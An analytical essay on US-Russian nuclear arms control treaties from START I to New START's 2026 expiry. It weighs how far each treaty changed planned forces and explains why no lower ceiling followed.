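Both sides met the final limits of START I and New START, but that doesn't show that the treaties worked. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states choose which agreements to sign, and mostly choose ones they will find easy to keep. They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states usually keep their agreements even when nobody punishes violations. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

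They propose to measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries to show that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, each country would charge a 100 percent tariff. Larger tariff cuts benefit both countries, but the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit. To deter cheating, each country threatens to suspend cooperation for a number of periods. If a benefit loses about 5 percent of its value for each period of delay, threatening a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. A cut of 37 percent holds only if any violation would end cooperation permanently, and no threat can sustain a deeper cut.

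Downs and colleagues consider the SALT agreements shallow. SALT II would have let each side's total of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, much as both already planned. START I looks deeper. They ask whether treaties like it show that deep agreements without enforcement provisions play an important role in arms control, and reply, "There is no easy answer", because START I may be shallower than it appears. They would normally estimate what a state would have done without the treaty from its forces at signature or from the earlier trend. For START I, both of these describe the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when the cuts were due.

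The START series partly fits their argument. START II, which required the most from Russia, never took effect, while SORT required almost nothing and was ratified easily. But good compliance with START I does not show that it was shallow, because each side could punish cheating by stopping its own cuts or leaving the treaty on six months' notice.

### Is arms control possible only when nobody needs it?

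The strategist Colin Gray went further than Downs and colleagues. According to the library catalogue LibraryCat, his book *House of Cards* concludes that arms control has never worked because it never can. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, summarises Gray's "arms control paradox" as the claim that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, gives the example of Britain and France, with which the United States could easily reach agreements but doesn't need any. He thinks no agreement can reconcile Russian and Chinese aims with American ones.

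Gray's claim fits the timing of the treaties fairly well. The SALT agreements were made between bitter rivals and cut little, and the large reductions came when relations were improving. But relations can worsen after a treaty is signed, and the treaty may then restrain governments that could no longer negotiate one. The United States and Russia met New START's limits in February 2018, when Kristensen described their relations as at a post-Cold War low.

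Defenders of the treaties also argue that limits make the other side's forces more predictable, so neither side has to prepare for the worst case. Even Norris and Cochran credited the SALT treaties with some predictability, although the two sides had added more than 13,000 warheads since the first one. Trachtenberg doubts that limits produce restraint. American officials hoped the ABM Treaty would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but the Soviet Union built up its silo-threatening missiles faster after signing. That is good evidence that a limit on one kind of weapon may not restrain another, but weaker evidence on whether governments respect the limits they accept.

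### The plans compared with the results

One can judge how much a treaty changed by comparing the force a country had at the start, the force it already planned to have, and the force it had at the deadline. If the planned force was already within the treaty's limit, the treaty probably did little to cause the cut.

The table shows these numbers in warheads. For SORT, the starting figures are the Congressional Research Service's estimates of how many warheads each force could carry. There were no official totals under New START's counting rules when the two presidents signed it, so its rows start from February 2011. Each treaty counted warheads differently, so the figures are not comparable across treaties.

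| | At the start | Already planned or forecast | Ceiling | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I, United States | 10,563 | No overall figure, but many retirements already scheduled | 6,000 | 5,949 |
| START I, Soviet Union, then Russia | 10,271 | About 5,000, offered in October 1991 | 6,000 | About 5,520 |
| SORT, United States | About 7,100 | 1,700 to 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,126 in May 2009 |
| SORT, Russia | Close to 6,000 | 1,624 to 2,064 | 2,200 | Roughly 2,400 in February 2011 (estimate) |
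| New START, United States | 1,800 | Up to 2,200 by SORT's count | 1,550 | 1,350 |
| New START, Russia | 1,537 | No published figure | 1,550 | 1,444 |

### START I: a real effect on some weapons

Both arsenals were still growing in the 1980s. Norris and Cochran calculated that the Soviet Union added 3,400 strategic warheads during Ronald Reagan's presidency and the United States added 2,100. START I's cuts were very deep compared with that trend.

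By late 1991 the Soviet trend had reversed. An American intelligence brief from that October, the National Intelligence Council's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991), discusses Gorbachev's decision to go 1,000 warheads below START I's level. It says the Soviet republics were pressing him to cut defence spending, and that he also hoped the United States would make similar cuts. Economic trouble might therefore have taken the Soviet force below the ceiling anyway. But if each side's cuts depended partly on the other's, the American force might not have followed without a treaty.

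Russia's force kept shrinking after START I no longer required it to. According to the Congressional Research Service, it fell from about 5,520 warheads in December 2001 to 3,897 in July 2009 under the treaty's counting rules, so the overall ceiling of 6,000 probably did little to reduce it. The American total barely changed, from 5,949 to 5,916, though the United States also removed warheads in ways START I did not count.

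The limit on heavy missiles is a better candidate. Of the 154 SS-18s that the Soviet Union had to lose, 104 were in Kazakhstan, and Russia would probably have had trouble keeping those whatever the treaty required. Russia had 204 on its own territory, so it had to scrap 50, which counted as 500 warheads. It still had 166 in July 2001, which left 12 to remove in the last five months before the deadline. By July 2009 it had 104, an average cut of only six or seven a year after the deadline. The faster pace just before the deadline suggests that the limit affected at least the timing of the cuts. Ageing could explain the later decline.

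START I also affected American warheads. Just before the deadline, the United States took hundreds of warheads off its total by lowering the number counted on weapons that stayed in service, so old age cannot explain those reductions. Nor was the American military insisting on more than 6,000 warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved going down to between 2,000 and 2,500 under a future START III. The United States seems to have kept the extra warheads until START I required it to remove them.

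### START II: cuts that did not happen

START II would have banned ICBMs with several warheads, but it never took effect, so its history shows what Russia did without the ban. Russian officials had told the Duma that the banned missiles would wear out by 2007 anyway. If they were right, the treaty's failure should have made little difference.

In July 2009, about a year and a half after START II's final deadline would have passed, Russia still had 104 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 120 SS-19s with six, according to the Congressional Research Service. These missiles counted as 1,760 warheads. START II would have allowed no SS-18s and 105 SS-19s with one warhead each. Russia would probably have built some additional single-warhead missiles under START II, so the net cut would have been smaller than the difference between these totals. But the old missiles lasted longer than forecast, and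 ageing had not removed the multiple-warhead missiles that the treaty would have banned.

START II influenced American forces even though it never entered into force. In 1994 the United States planned a force that would fit the treaty. It would have 14 Trident submarines instead of 18 and no Peacekeepers, the newest American ICBMs, which carried ten warheads each. The United States later made both cuts, and the Air Force deactivated the last of its 50 Peacekeepers in September 2005 (Congressional Research Service 2006).

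### The law against early cuts

Those reductions could have come sooner. In November 1997 the U.S. Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to go below 71 B-52H bombers, 18 Trident submarines, 500 Minuteman IIIs and 50 Peacekeepers. The defence secretary could waive the restriction if START II entered into force, but before the United States could take large numbers of weapons out of service early, the president still had to report to Congress on whether it would be doing so much faster than Russia.

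Congress intended the law to press Russia to ratify START II, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Bill Bars Unilateral Nuclear Reductions, Orders Posture Review* (2000). If the United States had cut its forces anyway, Russia would have had less to gain from ratifying. But the Duma did not approve the treaty until 2000, and in the meantime the United States had to maintain weapons its government wanted to retire.

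Administration officials testified in 1999 that retiring the four oldest Trident submarines would save $5 billion to $6 billion by 2005 without weakening deterrence. House and Senate negotiators agreed that August to allow it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Compromise Reached on Trident Subs* (1999). The president first had to certify, among other things, that the cut would not discourage Russia from ratifying START II or prevent the United States from putting warheads back on its missiles. The United States still had to keep its Peacekeeper missiles. Keeping them until 2007 would cost more than $700 million, according to Senator Jon Corzine's bill to repeal the restriction, the *Strategic Arms Flexibility Act of 2001* (U.S. Congress, 2001).

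Russia's approval of START II removed the law's original purpose, but Congress renewed the restriction that October. Senator Bob Kerrey had tried every year to repeal it. In 2000 he lost to a rival amendment in a nearly party-line vote.

The law is good evidence that a treaty process can delay cuts. A government that expects to trade a weapon for a concession has a reason to keep it, even when the weapon has little other use. The negotiations may not have caused all of the delay, though, because some members of Congress may have wanted a larger force anyway and used the treaty to argue for it. The law also weakens the sceptical claim, because it shows that American reductions were not automatic after the Cold War. For several years, Congress made them depend on Russia's acceptance of a treaty.

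### SORT: almost no effect on the numbers

SORT fits the sceptical claim best. Bush had announced the American cuts before the talks began, and Russia's decline would probably have taken its arsenal below the treaty's ceiling anyway.

The Congressional Research Service worked out two possible Russian forces for the end of SORT. In both, Russia kept six missile submarines and 65 bombers. If it built 30 new ICBMs a year with three warheads each, it would have 2,064 warheads. If it built ten a year with one warhead each, it would have 1,624. Both totals were below SORT's ceiling of 2,200, so the treaty would not have required Russia to give up anything.

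The forecasts now look too low, since Russia may still have had roughly 2,400 warheads in early 2011, partly because it had kept many of its old missiles. SORT's ceiling might therefore have required a small Russian cut after all if New START had not replaced the treaty before it was due to end.

SORT's main value to Russia was as insurance, though weak insurance, that later American presidents would keep to Bush's cuts.

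### New START: cuts for the United States, a limit for Russia

The two governments exchanged their first New START data soon after the treaty entered into force, and the State Department published the totals in June 2011. Collina reported in *Russia Below Some New START Limits* that Russia had already met most of its obligations. On 5 February 2011, it was 13 warheads below the limit of 1,550. It had 521 deployed missiles and bombers and could have added a third more without exceeding the limit of 700. It was over only the limit on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers combined, by 65.

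The United States exceeded all three limits, by 250 warheads, 182 deployed missiles and bombers, and 324 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Judging by these figures alone, New START required the United States to cut its forces and let Russia keep its own unchanged. Critics who called the treaty one-sided had a point about the cuts, although the limits were equal.

Those figures overstate the American cuts in working weapons, because many of the excess launchers were already out of use. American plans from before New START give a better comparison. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Bush administration intended to deploy 450 Minuteman IIIs and 14 submarines with 24 missile tubes each. When the treaty expired, the United States had 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs and 20 working tubes on each submarine. It is reasonable to give New START most of the credit for that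 difference of 50 missiles and 56 tubes, and for the conversion of 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use. A later president might have made some of the same cuts to save money, but the earlier plan did not require them.

By September 2011 Russia was back above the limit of 1,550 warheads, with 1,566, while its deployed missiles and bombers had fallen slightly, to 516, according to State Department totals. Kristensen calculated that the two countries together had 19 more deployed warheads than in February and 65 fewer deployed missiles and bombers. Russia was evidently able to add warheads even as it retired missiles, so the limit still mattered even though Russia had earlier been below it.

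The Russian total later rose much higher, before falling below 1,550 in time for the 2018 deadline. Much of that fall probably came from retiring old missiles that Russia was replacing anyway. But Russia also took warheads off some missiles that stayed in service, and it had no obvious reason to do so by February 2018 except the treaty. New START therefore deserves some credit for the reduction, but the published totals do not show how many warheads Russia removed this way, so nobody outside the two governments can say how much.

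## How long did the treaties last, and what happened when New START ran out?

START I lasted its full fifteen years. SORT lasted less than eight because New START replaced it. New START lasted fifteen years, including its one extension. When it expired on 5 February 2026, no earlier limit replaced its ceilings.

### End dates and exits

| | START I | SORT | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 15 years from entry into force | Until 31 December 2012 | 10 years from entry into force |
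| Extension | Five years at a time, as often as the parties agreed | By agreement, for any length | Once, by up to five years |
| Notice of withdrawal | Six months | Three months | Three months |
| Reason for withdrawal | "Extraordinary events" that jeopardized the country's supreme interests | None needed | The same as START I |
| When the final ceilings applied | December 2001 to December 2009 | Never | February 2018 to February 2026 |

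START I and New START each allowed seven years for the cuts, and their final ceilings then lasted eight years. New START's final ceilings would have lasted three years if the treaty had not been extended.

No government used the withdrawal clauses of these three treaties. When Russia stopped cooperating in 2023, it suspended its participation instead of withdrawing.

### Why the treaties were temporary

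In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models why states put end dates in their agreements. The governments in her model expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. They find out only by living under it, and they learn slowly because temporary disturbances hide the lasting effects. A limited term lets them sign anyway and correct the division later. But renegotiating is a burden, so they don't want the term to be too short.

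Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, while West Germany and Italy feared being locked into a treaty that might hurt their nuclear industries. They compromised on a 25-year term, followed by a conference to decide on an extension. By 1995 the members had seen how the treaty worked, and they made it permanent. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested a related argument on a random sample of agreements and found that states used limited terms more often when the future was more uncertain and when they were more averse to risk.

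This helps explain START I, whose negotiators could not know what either country's forces or politics would look like in 2009. It also fits the American complaint about New START. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told other governments that the 2010 limits were out of date because of China's buildup and Russian weapons the treaty did not cover. Because the treaty had an end date, the United States did not have to withdraw over such changes. But in Koremenos's account, a limited term is also supposed to give the parties an occasion to renegotiate. START I's expiry did lead to a new treaty, fourteen months late, but New START's expiry has not led to one.

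### The extension of 2021

New START's original term was due to end on 5 February 2021. Liang and Kimball recount that the first Trump administration resisted extending it while trying to bring China into three-way talks. China, whose arsenal was far smaller, refused. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them.

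That autumn the administration offered a short extension without China. In return it wanted Russia to freeze its entire warhead stock, including the stored and short-range warheads that no START treaty had limited, and to accept new verification measures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia rejected the proposal. Russia did say on 20 October that it would accept a one-year freeze if the United States added no other conditions. The United States insisted on verifying the freeze, and the talks went no further.

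Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the deadline. The next day, his administration proposed the full five-year extension, and the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes on 26 January. Both chambers of Russia's parliament approved the extension on 27 January, and it took effect on 3 February.

The US Senate did not vote on the extension because in 2010 it had already consented to Article XIV, which allowed the two governments to agree on one. The Senate could hardly have approved a new treaty in two weeks.

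Critics thought Biden should have asked for something in return. In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension "naive". Russia's partial acceptance of the freeze suggests that the deadline gave the United States some leverage. But Russia had not agreed to the verification the United States wanted, and nobody could have negotiated it in the sixteen days he had. Biden might have tried a shorter extension to keep pressure on Russia, though under Article XIV that would probably have used up the only extension available. The five-year extension kept the ceilings in place and brought two more years of data exchanges, but no inspections.

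### Putin's offer and the expiry

On 22 September 2025, President Putin said that Russia would keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Both commitments would have been political promises, since the treaty did not allow a second extension. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges.

President Trump told a reporter that Russia's proposal "sounds like a good idea to me", but the United States never formally replied. The day before the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that its ideas had been "deliberately left unanswered", according to Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026). On 5 February, Trump wrote that American experts should instead work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

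Opponents of the offer objected mainly to the lack of verification. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argued that Russia had been violating the treaty for years and was now offering limits that nobody could check. Thomas Wright, who served on Biden's National Security Council staff, also thought the United States should not have kept to the limits without inspections. He called the treaty's last years a "zombie extension", according to RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026).

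The offer also lacked definitions. Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* that without agreed rules, each government decides for itself which weapons count. Lewis gave the example of the Oreshnik, a new Russian missile that he thinks Putin treats as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, favoured accepting the offer. She told a Senate committee that the United States would be worse off if it had to respond to China's buildup and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at the same time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Her argument does not depend on trusting Russia, because the United States could have stopped observing the limits at any time and its satellites would probably have revealed a large Russian increase.

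There were gaps in treaty caps on strategic weapons before New START expired, as Gottemoeller has pointed out to Lewis, although the Federation of American Scientists called the expiry the first time since 1972 without one. The 1972 freeze expired in October 1977 and SALT II never took effect, so no treaty in force limited strategic offensive forces until START I in 1994. Both sides said they would respect the expired freeze, and both largely kept to SALT II until the United States deliberately exceeded it in 1986. No final ceiling applied between December 2009 and February 2018 either, but for most of that time the two governments were working towards New START's deadline, whereas in 2026 they had no deadline to work towards.

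### Why no earlier ceiling came back

By 2026 START I had expired and New START had replaced SORT, so there was no older limit left to apply.

The negotiators could have kept the last ceiling in force until a new treaty replaced it, or brought back an earlier, higher one. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, including those at bomber bases. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* puts the American total at about 1,770 deployed warheads of all kinds. Bringing back SORT's limit of 2,200 would have let each country add roughly 400 warheads. START I's limit of 6,000 would not have restrained either country much.

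A treaty with no end date would also have been harder for the United States to leave. It could end New START's limits in 2026 by doing nothing, but to leave a permanent treaty it would have had to give notice and state its reasons. That is a modest obstacle, since the United States withdrew from both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty, which had no end dates, and DiNanno's speech shows that the administration had its reasons ready. Still, Trump had called Putin's offer a good idea and then left it unanswered, and a president that undecided might not have given notice. The disadvantage is that permanent limits are harder to accept in the first place, as Koremenos's work suggests.

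### Was there an informal understanding?

On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that the two countries were close to an arrangement to observe its terms for at least six months while they negotiated. Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had discussed the arrangement with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi during talks on Ukraine. One American official called it "a handshake". The next day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start negotiations soon.

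On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said of the reported deal, "I know of no such agreement". He added that the matter was "still in the President's hands".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Axios had also reported that the draft still needed both presidents' approval, and that the State Department's arms control officials had not taken an active part in the talks. Peskov mentioned no numbers. Most likely, the envoys reached a tentative understanding that Trump never approved, so Yeaw could truthfully say that he knew of no agreement.

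By early August, six months after the treaty expired, the promised negotiations had not taken place. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all. In late September, Peskov said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

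On 11 February, Russian Foreign Minister Lavrov told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, which gives each side some reason to stay within them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

### Has either side added warheads?

The estimates below come from the Federation of American Scientists and from Kristensen and colleagues. They show how many warheads each country could add to its existing forces.

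| | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 realistically, 800 to 900 at most | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| ICBMs | Up to 400 | About 400 | Up to several years |

Public evidence from the first half of 2026 shows preparations for an increase, mostly American, but no increase. The Air Force told The War Zone that it could put several warheads on its Minuteman III missiles and make all its B-52s nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. On 3 March it tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed reentry vehicles, according to Air Force Materiel Command (2026). Such a test preserves the option of loading several warheads on each missile but does not change the deployed force.

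Of the 41 converted B-52s, 30 are in the active fleet, ten are in storage and one crashed, according to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*. If the administration uses its authority to reverse the conversions, the law requires the work to start within 30 days of New START's expiry and finish by the end of 2029.

Congress had already provided $62 million in July 2025 for work on the 56 disabled submarine tubes, to be done after 1 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects strong internal opposition to reactivating the tubes and thinks the work could take months or years. The Navy can add warheads much sooner by loading more onto the missiles its submarines already carry. Those submarines carry about 70 percent of America's deployed warheads (Wolfe, 2026, *Statement of Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe*).

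In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused the United States of letting the treaty lapse so that it could use its stored warheads. But he acknowledged that Washington had not officially announced any increase, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). Russia would have had good reason to publicise an American increase if it had found one.

Kristensen and colleagues wrote this spring that Russia also appeared to be within the old limits. Their estimate isn't precise enough to confirm this, since their figures for Russian missiles alone add up to 1,596 warheads, slightly above the limit of 1,550. Russia last declared its total, 1,549, in September 2022.

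A small increase on either side could easily have gone unnoticed. Lewis said in February that he would not be surprised if American submarines returned to sea with more warheads after their next port visits, and neither the Russians nor the public would be able to tell.

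## Why did no lower ceiling follow New START?

In June 2013 President Obama offered to lower the limit on deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, but Russia refused. It objected to American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, and wanted other nuclear powers to join any further cuts. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made negotiations much harder. By 2026 China's growing arsenal had also given the United States a reason not to go lower.

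### The offer in Berlin

Obama made the offer at the Brandenburg Gate on 19 June 2013, saying he had concluded that the United States could protect itself and its allies with up to one-third fewer deployed strategic weapons (The White House, *President Obama Speaks to the People of Berlin*, 2013). A one-third cut would have lowered New START's limit of 1,550 warheads to between 1,000 and 1,100 (Morley and Kimball, *Obama Calls for Deeper Nuclear Cuts*).

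The number of warheads a country needs depends on what its president wants them to do. Obama had just issued guidance that, according to the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Strategy of the United States* (2013), narrowed American nuclear strategy to the objectives necessary for deterrence. Republican critics pointed out that the general in charge of the nuclear forces had told Congress in 2010 that New START's arsenal was "exactly what is needed today". He said this before the guidance changed, so he could have been right even if fewer warheads were enough under the new guidance.

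Obama wanted to negotiate the cut rather than make it alone. A cut to 1,000 warheads each would have removed 654 American warheads and 480 Russian ones from the totals declared in March 2013, so on these numbers Russia would have gained from the deal.

President Putin said the same day that Russia could not allow anyone to reduce "the effectiveness of our nuclear forces", TASS reported. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that before replying Russia would consider issues including missile defence, non-nuclear precision weapons, possible weapons in space and the countries that stayed out of arms control agreements, according to Interfax's *Russia to take time to thoroughly analyze Obama's arms cuts proposal* (2013). OSW, a Warsaw research institute, concluded in *Russia and President Obama's disarmament initiative* (2013) that Russia did not want a lower ceiling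 and would use any talks mainly to restrict American missile defences.

### Missile defence and conventional weapons

The United States and Russia signed New START without settling their dispute over missile defence. The day before the signing, Russia declared that the treaty could be "effective and viable" only if the United States did not build up its missile defences (U.S. State Department, *Statement of the Russian Federation Concerning Missile Defense*, 2010). The United States replied that it would keep improving them. No treaty had limited these defences since the ABM Treaty ended in 2002.

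In March 2013 the United States cancelled the fourth phase of its planned European missile defence system, which was meant to be able to intercept ICBM warheads. In April it offered to share information about its missile defence programs. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov replied that the system "remains global" and that its parts still surrounded Russia, according to RIA Novosti's *Moscow Links More Nuclear Cuts to Missile Defense* (2013). Russia wanted a legal guarantee that the defences would not be aimed at its missiles. Brookings' *Moscow should stop stonewalling on arms cuts*, published two weeks after the Berlin speech, argues that the Kremlin knew the Senate would never approve such a guarantee.

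Brookings also points out that the defences were small. The United States planned to have at most 44 interceptors able to engage strategic warheads by 2017, fewer than the 68 around Moscow. Even if every American interceptor worked, 956 warheads in a Russian attack of 1,000 would get through.

Russia's worry makes more sense if the United States attacks first. If an American attack destroyed 90 percent of Russia's deployed warheads, Russia would have 155 left under a ceiling of 1,550, or 100 under a ceiling of 1,000. If 44 interceptors each stopped one warhead, 111 would get through under the higher ceiling and 56 under the lower one. Even 56 would be catastrophic for the United States, and real interceptors miss, but in this example the lower ceiling would cut Russia's retaliation by about half.

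Russia worried that long-range conventional weapons might be used in such a first strike. In May 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, Russia's top military officer, said deeper nuclear cuts should require parallel cuts in precision weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Skeptical of Any Deeper Nuclear Cuts* (2013). In a speech a year earlier, Putin had admitted that other countries were ahead in these weapons and said Russia would keep its nuclear weapons until it had conventional ones of comparable effect (RIA Novosti, *No Unilateral Disarmament for Russia*, 2012).

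Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control scholar and former deputy chairman of the Duma's defence committee, argues in *An Unnoticed Crisis* (2015) that Russia greatly exaggerated this threat. He says a conventional cruise missile attack on Russia's silos and mobile missiles would take days or weeks to prepare, and Russia might well respond with nuclear weapons. He compares the alarm to the Soviet reaction to Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" program, which never produced the missile defence the Soviets feared.

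Arbatov is probably right about the military threat, so missile defence and precision weapons do not fully explain the refusal. Russia also had less reason to want a treaty than in 2002, when its forces were shrinking for lack of money. By 2013 it was funding a programme to add 400 new strategic missiles and eight submarines by 2020. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the build-up partly to economic and power interests in the Kremlin and the defence industry. Arbatov also says that arms control had been very unpopular in Russia since 2010.

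### Short-range weapons and the Senate

The United States had its own condition, which was that the next treaty cover short-range (tactical) weapons and warheads in storage. Russia had about 2,000 tactical warheads, while the United States kept about 180 bombs in five European NATO countries. Russia refused to discuss its tactical weapons until the United States had removed the bombs and dismantled their storage sites (The Moscow Times, *Hitting the Re-Start Button*, 2013).

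Arbatov explains why each side found the other's position unreasonable. Russian officials saw the American bombs as an addition to the strategic arsenal, because aircraft based in Europe could drop them deep inside Russia. American officials were thinking of their allies, who lived within range of Russia's tactical weapons.

These weapons are also hard to count. In peacetime the warheads are in storage, and the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them can also carry conventional weapons. New START's method of inspecting deployed missiles would not have worked for them.

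Obama could not easily drop the subject of tactical nuclear weapons, because he had promised the Senate to seek talks on them within a year of New START's entry into force. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Ideology Trumps Facts at Brandenburg Gate* (2013) complained that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier and that Russia still had roughly ten times as many tactical weapons as the United States. A new treaty that ignored them would have had trouble winning the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate.

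Some analysts and officials suggested that the United States and Russia make parallel cuts without a treaty and check them with New START's inspections. Woolf (2013), in *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia*, a report for Congress, notes that the president could make such cuts without a vote in Congress. George H. W. Bush had withdrawn most American tactical nuclear weapons from overseas that way in 1991. Congress could still try to block the cuts by refusing to fund them.

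On the day of the Berlin speech, Bob Corker, who had voted for New START, and 23 other Republican senators wrote to Obama insisting that he make further reductions only by treaty. But senators never had an agreement to vote on, because Russia refused to negotiate one. In 2013, American domestic politics mattered mostly because it limited what Obama could offer, especially on missile defence.

### What changed after Crimea

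Russia turned down Obama's proposal nine months before it annexed Crimea in March 2014, so the annexation cannot explain the refusal. Relations were already poor before the annexation, and in August 2013 Obama called off a summit in Moscow. The reasons in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Travel to Russia* included a lack of progress on missile defence and arms control, and Russia's decision to grant asylum to Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets.

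Ukraine does help explain why the two governments did not try again. Bodner (2015) reported in *Fight Over Ukraine Darkens Future of Russia-U.S. Nuclear Arms Control* that both were still carrying out New START but that work on anything further had stopped. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments held three rounds of strategic stability talks under President Biden, which the United States broke off after the 2022 invasion. Nobody knows whether those talks would have led to a lower ceiling.

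The dispute over the INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, also began before Russia annexed Crimea but did most of its harm to arms control afterwards. In June 2013 Putin called the Soviet decision to sign the treaty incomprehensible, and his chief of staff said Russia could not observe it "endlessly". The United States later accused Russia of violating the treaty, and by 2015, Arbatov notes, some Republicans in Congress wanted to respond by leaving New START. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019.

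Russia's new delivery systems later became another obstacle. *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes "exotic" Russian weapons designed to evade missile defences and lists them among the things a new agreement should address. If that was their purpose, the unresolved dispute over defences helped create this obstacle.

### British, French and Chinese weapons

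The United States and the Soviet Union had left other countries' nuclear weapons out of their strategic treaties since the 1970s. By 2013 Russia no longer accepted this. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said cuts below New START's level would bring the two arsenals close to those of other countries, so all nuclear powers had to take part.

Brookings replied that France had about 300 nuclear weapons and that China and Britain had about 250 each. At 1,000 deployed warheads, Russia would still have had more than three times as many as any of them, without counting the thousands it kept in storage. Lavrov's argument is stronger if the three arsenals are combined, for a total of about 800 weapons. Two of the three countries were American allies, and OSW reports that Russia considered Britain's submarines closely tied to the American force. The Congressional Research Service notes that the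 United States has rejected including British and French forces. The disagreement predates 2014 and remains unresolved.

China's role has changed much more. In 2013 Obama was willing to make cuts without China, which then had about 250 warheads. China now has more than 600, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

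The American argument against a lower ceiling is that the United States now has to deter two large nuclear rivals at once. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States must "address the growing number of targets in China" and should put somewhat more warheads on its missiles. Obama's 2013 Berlin proposal rested on similar reasoning, but it led to a lower number of warheads because he wanted nuclear weapons for fewer tasks.

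CFR reports that China could match the American force by 2035. This is a serious reason to hesitate over a long-term American cut, but a weaker reason to add warheads now. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR that Russia and China would probably add warheads too, leaving the United States with "the same problem that you started with".

China has consistently refused to join the three-way reduction talks that Trump has sought since his first term. Arbatov reported in 2015 that the smaller nuclear powers wanted the United States and Russia to come down close to their levels first. The United States does not want to make such cuts while China is expanding its arsenal, so each country is waiting for the other to act first.

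It is also unclear how a joint limit on the United States, Russia and China would work. Equal ceilings at today's American and Russian levels would let China keep building for years, while equal percentage cuts would commit China to having the smallest arsenal. Arbatov found no agreement on which principle to use or which weapons to count.

### Are lower numbers harder in themselves?

The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed that large reductions had been possible because Cold War arsenals were so big, and that there was less room for further cuts as arsenals shrank. Weapons outside a treaty also matter more as its ceiling falls. The table compares several groups of such weapons with three warhead ceilings, using figures from about 2013. The last row is a hypothetical example of cheating.

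| Outside the limit | Compared with START I's 6,000 | Compared with New START's 1,550 | Compared with the proposed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 American interceptors | 0.7% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 800 British, French and Chinese weapons | 13% | 52% | 80% |
| 2,000 Russian tactical warheads | 33% | 129% | 200% |
| 300 hidden warheads | 5% | 19% | 30% |

Negotiators could ignore most weapons outside the treaty without much risk when the ceiling was 6,000 warheads, but at 1,000 they would have to accept more uncertainty or bring more weapons and countries into the treaty. Expanding the treaty would mean inspecting storage sites, which neither the United States nor Russia has allowed for this purpose, and bargaining with governments that have never accepted limits on their arsenals.

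But the danger is smaller than these percentages suggest. Deterrence depends on how many warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets, and Brookings doubts that a country could reasonably use more than tens of them. If each side had 1,000 deployed warheads, many of them on submarines at sea, neither could count on disarming the other, even if it had hidden 300 more. Hiding 300 would be a much more serious problem if each side had only 100 or 200.

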